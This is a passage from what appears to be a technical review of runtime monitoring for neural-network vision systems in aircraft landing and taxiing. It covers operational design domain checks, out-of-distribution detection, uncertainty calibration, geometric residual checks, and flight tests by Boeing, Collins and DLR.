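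In practice, fog would cause only some of the errors. If the monitor misses 1 in 10 errors in fog and 1 in 1,000 otherwise, the results are:

| Share of dangerous errors that occur in fog | Errors missed overall | Hours per undetected error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 10 million |
| 1% | About 1 in 500 | About 5 million |
| 10% | About 1 in 92 | About 920,000 |
| All | 1 in 10 | 100,000 |

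Even if only 1% of the errors occur in fog, the rate of undetected errors doubles. Tests flown only in clear weather would not reveal this. The monitor would miss 1 error in 1,000 in those tests, leading the manufacturer to claim a rate of 1 undetected error in 10 million hours.

### When is it legitimate to multiply?

Two systems can fail together even if they share no parts, because some situations are difficult for both. If the AI has just failed on an approach, that approach is probably a hard one, so the monitor is more likely than usual to fail too. Littlewood and Rushby cite repeated experiments in which separately developed programs did not fail independently. The probability that both systems fail is the product of their failure rates plus a term, which engineers rarely know, for how much the same cases are difficult for both.

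Their way around the problem is to ask a different question about the second system. Instead of asking how often the monitor fails, they ask how likely it is to contain any flaw that could make it miss a dangerous error. They call a monitor with no such flaw "perfect". The argument has four steps:

1. An undetected failure requires a dangerous error by the component and a miss by the monitor.
2. A perfect monitor never misses, so the monitor must be imperfect.
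3. The monitor either contains a flaw or does not, and this does not vary from one approach to the next. The fact that the component has failed on a particular approach is therefore no evidence that the monitor is imperfect.
4. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

To be safe, the calculation assumes that an imperfect monitor misses every error. After adding a term for shared equipment, they obtain:

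undetected dangerous errors per hour ≤ *M* + *F* × *P*

*F* is the rate of dangerous errors by the component, *P* is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and *M* is the rate of undetected errors caused by anything the two share. If *F* is 1 in 10,000 hours and *P* is 1 in 1,000, their product is again 1 in 10 million hours. If a shared sensor also causes one undetected error per million hours, the total rises to 1.1 per million hours. The sensor causes almost all of these errors, so improving the monitor's software would barely reduce the total.

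*P* is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, not the miss rate from the earlier calculation. A monitor known to miss 1 error in 1,000 is certainly imperfect, so its *P* is 1 and the formula gives it no credit. It may still be useful, but its manufacturer would have to show that in another way.

The argument depends on several conditions:

- The monitor must be simple enough for analysis, preferably mathematical proof, to make perfection believable. If it fails once in its final testing, the claim is lost and the developer has to replace it.
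- There must be good evidence for the component's failure rate. For systems that act on demand, Littlewood and Rushby think random testing can support figures down to about 1 failure in 10,000 demands, provided that the test cases have the same mix as real operations.
- The calculation must include everything the two share.
- Assessors must have no common reason to doubt both, such as a suspicion that the developers misunderstood the safety requirement.

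Littlewood and Rushby consider values of *P* between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for a well-verified channel. They acknowledge that nobody had experience assessing such probabilities, so the figures are expert judgement.

A monitor can work exactly as designed and still give the wrong result if it checks the wrong property. In 1997 an Airbus A300, American Airlines Flight 903, stalled and rolled rapidly. Its monitoring system treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible, so it registered a data bus fault and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover. The roll was real, and the monitor had worked as specified. Similarly, a monitor could measure image contrast perfectly and still accept a clear image in which the network has misidentified a taxiway as the runway.

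Littlewood and Rushby recommend taking the monitored property directly from the *safety case*, the structured argument that the whole system is safe. For our landing, the property might be that the aircraft stays within a corridor leading to the correct runway. The monitor only has to compare the aircraft's position with a map, so proving its software correct is realistic. If the position and map are right, it would catch a drift towards the taxiway in fog or sunshine, but it would not catch a vehicle on the runway.

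### Can the monitor itself be a learned component?

A learned monitor can catch problems that nobody knows how to describe in rules. Engineers can set a minimum contrast, but they cannot list every way an image might differ from the training data. Fenn and colleagues note that many out-of-distribution detectors are learned for this reason. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, asks whether it is always possible to define a monitor and backup that are easier to verify than the component they protect. It may well not be possible when the monitor has to recognise unfamiliar images.

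A learned monitor is less independent of the network it watches. If developers train both on the same images, both have the same gaps. A second set of images helps only if it fills those gaps, and two teams could easily both fail to photograph wet taxiways in fog. Assessors also have little reason to believe that a learned monitor is perfect, so they can't use Littlewood and Rushby's argument. EASA's 2024 position rules out a learned monitor for now if the monitor has to meet level A.

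Independence is weakest when the monitor reads signals from inside the network. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) models such a monitor for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The monitor checks values in three of the network's layers for patterns linked to errors of more than 1 metre in position or 5 degrees in heading. If the check fails enough times in a row, the system aborts. The monitor needs no extra sensor and can react to errors that do not show up in weather data. But it depends on the same camera, pre-processing and training as the network, so a failure in any of these could affect both.

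Grosvenor and colleagues accept a model's own confidence score as useful evidence, but not as an independent check, because the score "shares every blind spot of the model it is judging". A model can be confident and wrong in conditions it has never encountered.

A learned monitor is easiest to justify as an addition to a simple one. The designer can let the learned monitor trigger a go-around but not let it stop the simple monitor from triggering one. As long as the learned monitor is isolated, its mistakes can cause extra false alarms but no extra missed detections. The simple monitor has to meet level A by itself, and the manufacturer does not use the learned monitor to justify a lower level for the network.

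### The Boeing taxiing tests

The best-known attempt to build diverse monitors for an aviation network came from Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The programme aimed to combine proofs made during design with monitoring during operation, according to *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023).

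Boeing provided an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway or taxiway. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023) describes a neural network with more than two million parameters that uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate how far the nose wheel is from the centreline. Conventional software uses this estimate to steer. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline (*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, 2020).

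A team led by Collins Aerospace added runtime assurance, following an industry standard for the pattern. As Cofer describes it, there were four monitors:

- The GPS monitor calculated the distance from the centreline from satellite velocity measurements. It was the preferred source.
- The computer-vision monitor found the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection. It took over if GPS was unavailable or less accurate, and it could correct the GPS position.
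- The inertial monitor worked from measured accelerations when neither of those sources was available, starting from the best earlier estimate.
- The confidence monitor checked whether the camera image resembled the training data. The system used it to recover from a temporary intervention.

A selector chose the position estimate with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager then ordered the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. The team generated both from formal specifications, with proofs that they were correct. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft did not have to stop unnecessarily on the runway.

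To test the system, the team deliberately trained networks poorly. One learned only from morning images and had to steer at 4 p.m., while another learned only from afternoon images and had to steer at noon. Cofer reports that the monitors kept the aircraft safe in both cases by slowing or stopping it according to its predicted distance from the centreline. Cofer does not give the number of runs, missed detections or false alarms, so the tests show that the design can work but not how reliably.

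The tests also suited the monitors, because a change in daylight alters the camera images but does not affect GPS. Worn or covered markings would be a harder case, because they could cause the network and the computer-vision monitor to fail together. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) lists such markings among the possible causes of an aircraft leaving the centreline. The links between the monitors are another weakness, because a wrong visual estimate could corrupt the GPS position and then the inertial one. A taxiing aircraft can also stop, which is not an option on final approach.

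*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes the team's later work on collision avoidance, which it demonstrated with a Boeing test aircraft and a second aircraft playing the intruder. A neural network and a conventional backup planner each proposed an avoidance route. The runtime assurance system predicted how far each route would keep the aircraft from the intruder, then selected one. The tests included a network that the team had deliberately made defective. Separate mathematical analysis of a collision-avoidance network found a case in which the aircraft did not turn away from an approaching intruder at the minimum distance. Cofer concluded in 2023 that complex networks, such as those for vision, could not yet meet the objectives for the most critical functions.

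Work on automated taxiing continued with EASA, which partnered with Boeing to try out future requirements for machine learning on board aircraft. Inside Unmanned Systems describes a planned system that receives a taxi clearance by radio, reads it back, plans a route and follows it. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing demonstrated an automated taxi system on a Cessna Caravan at NASA's Ames Research Center.

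Runtime assurance has also worked on a much faster aircraft, the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes flights in September 2024 in which software smoothly blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller, instead of switching abruptly between them. The software completed all 14 test points, including some in which pilots deliberately tried to break the safety limits. This is good evidence that a trusted controller can restrain an untrusted source of commands in flight. But that source was a human pilot, so the flights did not test whether a monitor can recognise a mistake by a camera-based neural network.

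## How can the monitor tell that the aircraft has left its approved operating conditions?

Several times a second, the monitor checks each condition listed in the operational design domain (ODD) against its limit, and it registers a domain exit if any limit is crossed. Most of these checks compare one number with another, so engineers can write and verify them by conventional methods. Exits are much harder to detect when no sensor measures the relevant condition, or when each condition is acceptable by itself but the combination is new.

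### What an ODD contains

Under EASA's 2024 definition, an ODD lists the operating parameters, gives the range and distribution of each, and accounts for how they depend on each other. The distribution describes how values are spread within the range. For example, an ODD might allow the sun to be anywhere from 10 to 60 degrees above the horizon. If 95% of the training images came from the upper half of that range, there would be little evidence of how the network performs in low sun, even though the ODD permits it.

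EASA uses Daedalean's camera landing aid for light aircraft as an example. The main parameters for the whole system are altitude, glide slope, sideways deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather. The neural network's operational design domain (ODD) adds at least brightness and contrast, which depend on the camera. Its ranges can also be narrower, because the network may perform well enough in only some of the conditions the aircraft can fly in. Werner finds that EASA gives limited guidance on how to derive the network's ODD from the system's, so much depends on the developer's judgement. EASA does expect specialists to review the parameters, ranges and dependencies for errors and omissions.

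A poorly chosen parameter can make a correct check useless. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), give operation between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. as an example of an operational design domain (ODD) limit. A clock can check that easily, but what affects the aircraft's camera is the sun's position. At the latitude of Cologne, the midday sun is about 62 degrees above the horizon in late June and 16 degrees in late December. A limit on the sun's angle would be better for a camera, and a computer can calculate that angle from the date, the time and the aircraft's position.

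### What EASA expects the system to monitor

The 2024 concept paper contains four objectives for monitoring during operation:

- EXP-05: the system can monitor whether its inputs are within the ODD, in both range and distribution.
- EXP-06: it can monitor whether its outputs are within the performance limits set for the learned component.
- EXP-07: it can monitor whether the component's confidence in its outputs is at the specified level.
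- EXP-08: the results of all this monitoring are among the data that the developer arranges to record.

Range checks alone cannot meet EXP-05, because it also mentions distribution. A related objective, DA-02, includes ODD monitoring and the detection of out-of-distribution inputs in the component's requirements from the start.

Two further objectives cover the response. EXP-18 requires training and instructions to include procedures for handling what the monitor may report. EXP-19 requires that users be told of unsafe operating conditions in time to correct them. Both rely on a user, and Level 3B has none, so the designer would have to turn those procedures into automatic actions.

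EASA's 2024 objectives remain the most recent completed version until it finalises its June 2026 draft. That draft covers Level 3 and additional techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (November 2025) reported that a second rule proposal would follow in 2026.

### Turning the ODD into run-time checks

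Suppose the designers of the cargo aircraft start with the description "a normal approach to an approved runway, in clear daylight, with a working camera." They first replace each phrase with something measurable. The path angles below are those given earlier, and the other limits are illustrative.

| Condition in words | Measurable limit | Source during flight |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approach path | Path angle of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees | Satellite and inertial position |
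| Normal approach speed | 35 to 45 m/s | Airspeed sensor |
| Daylight | Sun at least 10 degrees above the horizon | Calculation from date, time and position |
| No fog | Visibility of at least 5 km | Airport weather report, sent by radio |
| Approved runway | Runway appears on a list | Stored database |
| Working camera | Image contrast above a minimum | Original camera image |

The second step is to write down the relations between parameters. For example, the permitted height depends on the distance to the runway. It is 71 to 123 m at one nautical mile and 36 to 62 m at half that distance, so a height of 100 m is within the limits at the first point but far too high at the second.

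Third, the designers allow for measurement error. If the measured height can be wrong by 5 m, the monitor should accept only 76 to 118 m at one nautical mile. Otherwise the aircraft could be outside the ODD while its instruments showed it just inside.

Fourth, they decide what happens when a measurement is missing or old. A weather report from 40 minutes ago may miss fog that has formed since. The safe choice is to treat an expired value as if the aircraft had left its approved operating conditions, although this makes the aircraft dependent on the radio link that delivers the reports.

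Finally, the monitor combines the results and counts the aircraft as inside the ODD only if every check passes. It records any check that fails, so an engineer reading the log can tell a speed problem from a camera problem.

### Why separate range checks are not enough

Low sun reflecting off a wet runway can produce glare that hides the painted markings. Suppose the developers recorded 1,000 approaches, 200 of them in low sun and 150 on a wet runway. If the two conditions were unrelated, about 30 approaches would have had both (1,000 × 0.2 × 0.15). But rain usually comes with cloud, so there might be none. If there were none, a monitor that checks each condition separately would still accept a low-sun approach to a wet runway just after a shower has cleared, although the network has never been tested in that combination.

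The number of combinations grows very quickly as parameters are added. Ten parameters, each divided into five bands, give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. The 6,410 training images in Dario and colleagues' runway experiment could cover at most 0.07% of them, even if no two images fell into the same combination. Collecting the data is harder than storing a list of which combinations they cover, since a monitor would need only one bit for each combination, or 1.2 megabytes in total.

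Engineers can reduce the number of combinations by removing those that cannot occur or do not matter. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, tried this on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. At the resolution they chose, four of its five parameters alone give more than 6 million combinations. However, the physics of an encounter links the parameters. For example, a large height difference can still turn into a conflict when two aircraft are a minute from their closest approach, but not when they are a few seconds from it.

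The researchers used such relations to remove about 60% of the combinations, but kept any whose importance was uncertain. Their method then lists the remaining combinations that contain no test data, so engineers can create scenarios to fill the gaps.

The same reduction would still leave 3.9 million combinations in the ten-parameter example. A band counts as covered once it contains a single data point, which is weak evidence about the rest of the band, so a wide band can hide an untested region. Using narrower bands reduces this risk but increases the number of combinations to cover.

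### Three ways to draw the boundary

A monitor can instead use a boundary that takes several parameters into account at once. There are three main options:

| Boundary | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Box of ranges | Accepts any values that are each within their limits | Accepts combinations that never occurred |
| Joint region | Encloses the recorded data, for example in a *convex hull*, the shape a tight wrapping would form around all the points | Fills in holes and hollows in the data |
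| Density threshold | Accepts a condition if enough recorded points lie nearby | Rejects safe but rare conditions, and depends on what counts as "enough" and "nearby" |

If the data include dry runways with the sun at any height but wet ones only in high sun, the box accepts a soaked runway in low sun. The hull rejects that case but still accepts a damp runway in fairly low sun, because it lies between conditions that did occur. A density threshold rejects both if the data contain no similar approaches.

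Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, developed a method closely related to the third option. It works as follows:

1. Each recorded condition becomes a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. The method removes near-duplicates.
2. Each point gets a bell-shaped score, which is 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. The bells are wide where points are close together and narrow where they are isolated.
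3. To score a new condition *x*, the method combines the local scores *a*₁(*x*), *a*₂(*x*) and so on: score(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *a*₁(*x*)) × (1 − *a*₂(*x*)) × … Two nearby points that contribute 0.6 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.
4. If engineers have examples of conditions that must be excluded, the method shrinks the bells around them until the score there is low enough.
5. A separate set of records determines the threshold for acceptance. Engineers choose what share of valid conditions they are willing to reject, such as 10%, and the method sets the threshold to match.

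The same data, in any order, always produce the same boundary, so a regulator could reproduce it. The score also falls gradually, which would let a monitor issue a warning before the aircraft reaches the boundary.

The researchers tested the method on two collision-avoidance systems whose real operational design domains (ODDs) they already knew. For the vertical system, they built a boundary from 622,110 recorded conditions and checked it against a million test points. More than 99% of the points it accepted were inside the real ODD, compared with 79% of all the test points. But with the threshold set to reject 10% of valid records, it accepted only 59% of the test points that were inside the real ODD. For the horizontal system, that figure was 46%. The method rejected much of each ODD because the recorded flights hadn't covered it. A monitor built this way would rarely miss an exit from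 the real ODD, but would raise many false alarms if aircraft started flying in the unrecorded parts.

In another test, the researchers created a hole in the vertical ODD by declaring off limits any encounter with less than 300 feet of vertical separation and less than 8 seconds to the closest approach. A convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of test points in this hole. The new method accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% when given examples of the forbidden conditions.

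The method is not generally more accurate than existing ones. A standard density estimate separated inside from outside points slightly better on each of four artificial two-parameter ODDs. The method's accuracy also depends on the threshold. In an artificial five-parameter ODD, a fixed threshold of 0.5 wrongly classified 86% of outside points as inside. With calibrated thresholds, the method excluded at least 93% of outside points in all three ODDs tested, including one with five parameters.

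A more basic limitation, which Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, is that the boundary encloses conditions that were common in the data, including unsafe ones. They also did not test what happens when flying conditions change after development. Their method can help experts find gaps and unexpected relations, but somebody still has to show that the network performs safely within the boundary.

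### The DLR flight tests

A DLR team tested an ODD monitor in flight (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025, *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*). The team studied a neural network that looks for people on an air taxi's landing site, so that the aircraft can abandon the landing if anyone is there. They used a six-rotor drone in place of the air taxi and mannequins in place of people, and made 12 flights at Cochstedt airport in Germany in October 2022.

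The monitor consisted of several smaller ones. The team chose the ODD limits from the available training data and engineering judgement, then deliberately flew outside some of them:

| Sub-monitor | What it used | ODD limit | What the flights included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | Satellite altitude minus the terrain height on a map | 20 to 50 m | 10 to 80 m |
| Speed | A second flight controller, carried for the experiment | Up to 10 m/s | 5 and 15 m/s |
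| Camera angle | The drone's attitude | Within 10 degrees of vertical | Vertical, and tilted 45 degrees forward and backward |
| Geofence | Satellite position | Four overlapping areas of the airfield | The same waypoints on every flight |
| Image quality | Brightness, saturation, edges, and a measure of contrast | Fixed limits, and similarity to the training images | Clear images, and blurred ones on the last flight |

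Each limit relates to how people appear in the images the network receives. If the drone flies too high, a person covers too few pixels. High speed can blur the image, and a tilted camera shows people from an unfamiliar angle. The geofence keeps the drone over the airfield's plain background, away from trees, streets and houses. A switch marked the network's results as trustworthy only if all the conditions were met and the image resembled the training data.

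The team took 6,993 images and labelled 587 of them by hand, in which mannequins appeared 684 times. Across all flights, the network detected 51% of these appearances, and 74% of its detections were correct. In images taken within the limits for height, speed and camera angle, it detected 87% of the mannequin appearances, and 96% of its detections were correct.

On the last flight, the team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a faulty camera. The drone flew at 40 m and 5 m/s with the camera vertical, so checks on height, speed and camera angle could not detect the fault. Brightness, saturation and contrast were also similar to those on other flights. Only the number of edges distinguished the blurred images, which all scored 0.01 or less on the team's scale, while every clear image scored at least 0.1.

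These results support the idea of filtering by operating conditions, but they say less about how good the monitor was. The researchers measured the network's errors, not how often the monitor itself missed an exit or raised a false alarm. Several other things remained untested:

- The monitor was not connected to the autopilot, so it never aborted a landing. Its results appeared on an operator's screen.
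- The network and the monitor did not run on independent hardware.
- All the flights took place in daylight and good weather, so fog, rain and low sun played no part.
- The tape imitated one kind of camera fault, and a gap that wide between clear and blurred images may not exist for a slightly dirty lens.

### Conditions that no sensor measures

The monitor can check only the conditions it has data on. The cargo aircraft has no sensor that detects water on a runway several kilometres ahead, so the monitor depends on a report from the ground. Fresh paint, roadworks beside the runway or a new building with a reflective roof might also affect the network, but the ODD would not include them unless somebody had thought of them.

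Sometimes the monitor measures a related quantity instead. DLR's camera-angle check used the drone's attitude, which is a good substitute as long as the camera stays fixed in its mount. If the mount worked loose, the camera could point the wrong way and still pass the check.

A sensor can also be in the wrong place. An instrument at the far end of the runway may correctly report 5 km of visibility there while the aircraft is about to fly into fog at the near end.

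Bad weather can impair the sensors when the monitor most needs them. Raindrops on the lens degrade both the image the network uses and the image in which the monitor measures contrast. Ice can block the probe that measures airspeed. If a sensor stops reporting, the monitor can treat the aircraft as outside its approved conditions. A wrong but plausible value is more dangerous because it passes the monitor's check. Designers can reduce this risk by having the monitor compare two sensors that work on different principles, such as checking measured airspeed against groundspeed from satellite navigation, with an allowance for wind.

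### Limits in the wrong place

Limits cause false alarms if they are too tight and missed detections if they are too loose. To set the limits well, engineers need to know where performance deteriorates.

The DLR flights show that the network performed worse outside the ODD, but not at what height its performance started to fall. The team tested heights of 40 m and 80 m, while the limit was 50 m. The network might still have performed well at 60 m, which would make the limit unnecessarily strict, or it might already have been getting worse at 45 m. In Dario and colleagues' runway experiment, the network did almost as badly inside the permitted positions and attitudes as outside them, so a monitor that enforced those limits would reject many approaches without making the accepted ones much safer.

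Even a well-placed limit can cause trouble when the aircraft flies close to it. In turbulence, the path angle might alternate between 3.7 and 3.9 degrees, crossing the 3.8-degree limit several times a second. If the monitor switched to the go-around and back each time, the aircraft would receive contradictory commands. Engineers call this problem *chattering*. Torens and colleagues mention it and leave open whether a learned component should regain control after the aircraft has left its approved operating conditions.

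One solution is to use different limits for leaving and returning. The monitor could register an exit at 3.8 degrees but not a return until the angle has fallen below 3.6 degrees. One nautical mile from the runway, the gap between those limits is about 6.5 m of height. For a landing, it is simpler to rule out any return on the same approach, so the aircraft completes any go-around it has started. A confirmation delay can also filter out brief crossings, but it makes the monitor react later to a real exit.

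### Why being inside the domain does not prove the output right

In the DLR tests, the network still missed 13% of the mannequins when height, speed and camera angle were all within the ODD, so it can be wrong about a single image that meets all three limits. The miss rate over a whole landing would probably differ, because the drone can hover and take many images of the same place.

A network's approval depends on its performance across a sample of conditions in the ODD. Its average error rate can be low even if it is nearly always wrong in a few situations. Stefani and colleagues similarly argue that testing every part of the ODD is necessary but does not guarantee correct behaviour there, because a test can exercise a faulty part of the system without triggering a visible error.

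The parameters also leave out most of what is in an image. The ODD checks give identical results for two approaches with the same height, speed, sun angle and visibility, even if on one of them a taxiway has been resurfaced and now looks much like a runway. If the network mistakes that taxiway for the runway, the monitor needs other evidence to detect the error, such as an unfamiliar pattern in the image or a conflict between the network's output and the satellite position.

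## How can the monitor tell that the AI is wrong when conditions look normal?

The monitor has no correct answer to compare with the network's, because a system that always knew where the runway was would make the camera network unnecessary. It has to rely on indirect signs of error. The image may be unlike the training images, the network's estimated uncertainty may be high, or its answer may be inconsistent with geometry, the previous image or another sensor. For a landing by camera, disagreement with another sensor is the most valuable sign, because it can reveal an error even when the network's uncertainty is low and its answers are consistent.

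### Unfamiliar images

An image contains too many values for the monitor to compare it directly with the training images. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the updated report of a project that EASA and Daedalean completed in 2021, describes ways to reduce each image to a much shorter list of numbers. One is to calculate simple properties such as brightness and contrast. Another is to use a network's internal *features*, the numbers its layers compute on the way to an answer.

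A feature-based detector of out-of-distribution inputs works as follows:

1. Engineers run the training images through the network and record the features.
2. They summarise what is normal, for example by the average and spread of each feature.
3. In flight, the monitor measures how far the features of each new image are from normal.
4. It rejects the image if the distance exceeds a threshold.

A common measure, the *Mahalanobis distance*, expresses each feature's deviation in units of that feature's usual spread. Suppose one feature normally varies by about 1 and another by about 10. A deviation of 5 is extreme for the first but ordinary for the second. If the two features are unrelated, the squared distance is (5/1)² + (5/10)² = 25.25, almost all of it from the first. The full formula also accounts for features that usually rise and fall together. Engineers can instead bound the recorded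 features with a range for each one or with a density threshold, as they can for the ODD.

All these methods lose information. Cima and colleagues point out that an unusual short list shows that the image is unusual, but an unusual image can still produce an ordinary list. Very different images can even produce nearly the same features, a problem called *feature collapse*. For example, a network trained to find long grey strips with white markings may have no feature that distinguishes a wet taxiway from a runway. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) proposes testing for feature collapse by withholding part of the training data and checking that the network still separates the withheld data from the rest.

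Cima and colleagues describe a real mistake of this kind, in which a network trained to detect aircraft identified a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images included R66 helicopters, whose rotors sit on a part shaped much like a cone. A feature-based detector might well have accepted the cone, because the shape that misled the network was familiar.

Dario and colleagues compared two such monitors in their runway experiment. The first measured brightness, saturation, the amount of edges and the variety of pixel values in each image. The second applied a box method to the network's features. On ordinary test images they caught almost the same number of errors, 41 and 40 of the 202 in every 1,000 images, but the image monitor rejected 150 correct results and the feature monitor only 66. The researchers then degraded the images artificially:

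| Degradation | Network errors per 1,000 images | Image monitor: errors caught / correct results rejected | Feature monitor: errors caught / correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 242 | 89 / 311 | 50 / 76 |
| Dense fog | 293 | 281 / 666 | 80 / 90 |
| Medium frosted blur | 386 | 60 / 134 | 62 / 108 |
| Strong random noise | 816 | 816 / 184 | 47 / 85 |

In dense fog, the image monitor rejected 947 of 1,000 images. It was detecting fog rather than errors, which is acceptable here because the ODD excludes fog. The feature monitor did worst under strong noise, where it missed 769 of 816 errors. Dario and colleagues attribute this to the monitor's dependence on the network. Under frosted blur, the two monitors together caught only 112 of 386 errors.

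### Calibrated uncertainty

Many networks attach a confidence score to each answer. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) tests runway detectors whose score combines the estimated probability that a box contains an object with the estimated probability that the object is a runway. This score looks like a probability but has no statistical guarantee. Confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the network is right, so that about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right.

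*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to estimate its own uncertainty. For each runway corner, the network gives a horizontal and a vertical position in pixels, each with a standard deviation, which is its estimate of the typical error. One training penalty depends on the squared ratio of the actual error to the stated deviation. A 4-pixel error gives a squared ratio of 16 if the stated deviation is 1 pixel, but only 1 if it is 4 pixels. A second penalty grows with the stated deviation, so training does not reward large deviations everywhere.

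The researchers used 10,093 training and 1,261 validation images from LARD, the same collection of landing images that Dario and colleagues used. The average error was 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, depending on the type of network, and all versions processed 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop. The version they examined for calibration was slightly overconfident, so they suggest increasing the deviations it outputs by about 20% for safety-critical use.

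This test was easier than a real landing. The researchers cropped each image to a small area containing the whole runway, so the network did not have to find the runway in the full picture. They also split the images randomly between training and validation. Dario and colleagues instead kept all images of each runway in the same set, because such images are so alike that a random split leaks information between the sets. Calibration on an unfamiliar runway could therefore be worse.

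A network can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated in particular conditions, as Valentin's 2022 thesis explains. Suppose the network always outputs a deviation of 1 pixel. If the true deviation is 0.8 pixels for 90% of images and 2.1 pixels for the 10% taken in low sun, the overall deviation is still about 1 pixel. A monitor that relied on the network's output would underestimate the uncertainty on every approach in low sun.

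*Conformal prediction* offers a firmer guarantee. Zouzou and colleagues used it to enlarge the box that a network draws around the runway. On a separate set of images, they measured how far each side had to move outwards for the box to enclose the true runway. To limit the overall risk of missing part of the runway to 10%, a designer can allow 2.5% for each of the four sides and choose margins that were enough in 97.5% of those images. Enclosing the whole runway matters because the next step looks for corners inside the box, and position estimates become unreliable with fewer than three.

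The guarantee requires new images to be *exchangeable* with the calibration images, as if they had all been shuffled together. Fog breaks this condition if the calibration set had none. Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies to the share of boxes that are large enough over many images, so it doesn't ensure that the box in the current image is large enough.

A monitor that uses calibrated uncertainty can reject distant or blurred runways for which the network reports a wide margin of error, but it will accept confident mistakes. Valentin and colleagues warn that their network may be severely wrong and highly confident on unfamiliar images, so they added a check that does not assume the reported uncertainty is correct.

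### Checking the answer against geometry

The check comes from satellite navigation, where it is called *receiver autonomous integrity monitoring* (RAIM). A faulty satellite can send a plausible but wrong signal, so the receiver uses more satellites than it needs and tests whether their signals agree. Runway corners can replace the satellites because their real positions are known from surveys.

For the cargo aircraft, the calculation has five steps:

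1. The network locates the four corners of the runway. Each has a horizontal and a vertical position in the image, which makes eight measurements.
2. Other sensors supply the aircraft's attitude, leaving three unknowns: distance from the runway, sideways position and height. The computer finds the position that best fits all eight measurements.
3. It calculates where the corners should appear from that position. The differences from the network's answers are the *residuals*, *r*₁ to *r*₈.
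4. It divides each squared residual by the variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation) and adds the results: *S* = *r*₁²/σ₁² + *r*₂²/σ₂² + … + *r*₈²/σ₈².
5. It raises a flag if *S* is above 15.1.

The threshold comes from the *chi-squared distribution*, which describes sums of squared random errors. Fitting three unknowns to eight measurements leaves 8 − 3 = 5 *degrees of freedom*, or spare measurements. If the network makes only ordinary random errors of the stated size, *S* averages 5 and exceeds 15.1 in 1% of images. At 30 images a second, this produces about 14 false flags in the last 46 seconds of the approach, so a single flag should not trigger a go-around.

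Suppose the runway is 45 m wide and 1,500 m long, and the aircraft is one nautical mile from the near end at a height of 97 m. One pixel covers half a metre at a distance of 1 km, and each measurement has a standard deviation of 1 pixel. The network places the near left corner 10 pixels too far to the right but locates the other three exactly. The best fit then leaves these residuals:

| Corner | Horizontal residual (pixels) | Vertical residual (pixels) |
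|---|---|---|
| Near left | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| Near right | −1.3 | 1.2 |
| Far left | −2.9 | −2.0 |
| Far right | −1.4 | −2.0 |

The squares of the residuals add up to a total, *S*, of about 38, so the monitor raises a flag. The largest residual is only 3.9 pixels because the fit spreads the 10-pixel error across all four corners. The fit also moves the estimated position about 200 m too far from the runway, 9 m too high and 4 m too far left. An error half as large would add only about 9 to *S*. With ordinary noise, *S* would then average about 14 and usually pass the check.

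### Errors that fit the geometry

Suppose the network shifts all four corners to the left, the near ones by 21.6 pixels and the far ones by 11.9. These shifts are larger than the one the monitor has just detected, but the shifted corners match the view from 20 m to the right of the centreline. The fit gives that position, the residuals contain only ordinary noise, and *S* stays around 5. If the aircraft is actually on the centreline, the flight controls would then steer it 20 m to the left, almost to the edge of the runway.

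Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* that any part of an error that looks like a change of position is absorbed into the position estimate, so only the rest shows up in the residuals. For example, if the network mistook a parallel taxiway for the runway, the check would easily detect the error when the taxiway is half as wide as the runway, but not when the two have the same width and length.

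This weakness is more serious for a camera than for satellites. Satellites can fail separately, but all four corners come from one image and one network, so a single cause can shift them together. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that their check weakens as the corner errors become more correlated and cannot detect perfectly correlated errors.

Their experiment shifted the far end of the runway by 184 m in the network's answers for the validation images, a fault that the check handles well. The resulting values of *S* were clearly separate from the normal ones, even though this version of the check had only two degrees of freedom because it also had to estimate the aircraft's attitude. This shows that the check can detect a large error affecting part of the runway, but the experiment did not include smaller errors or shifts of the whole runway.

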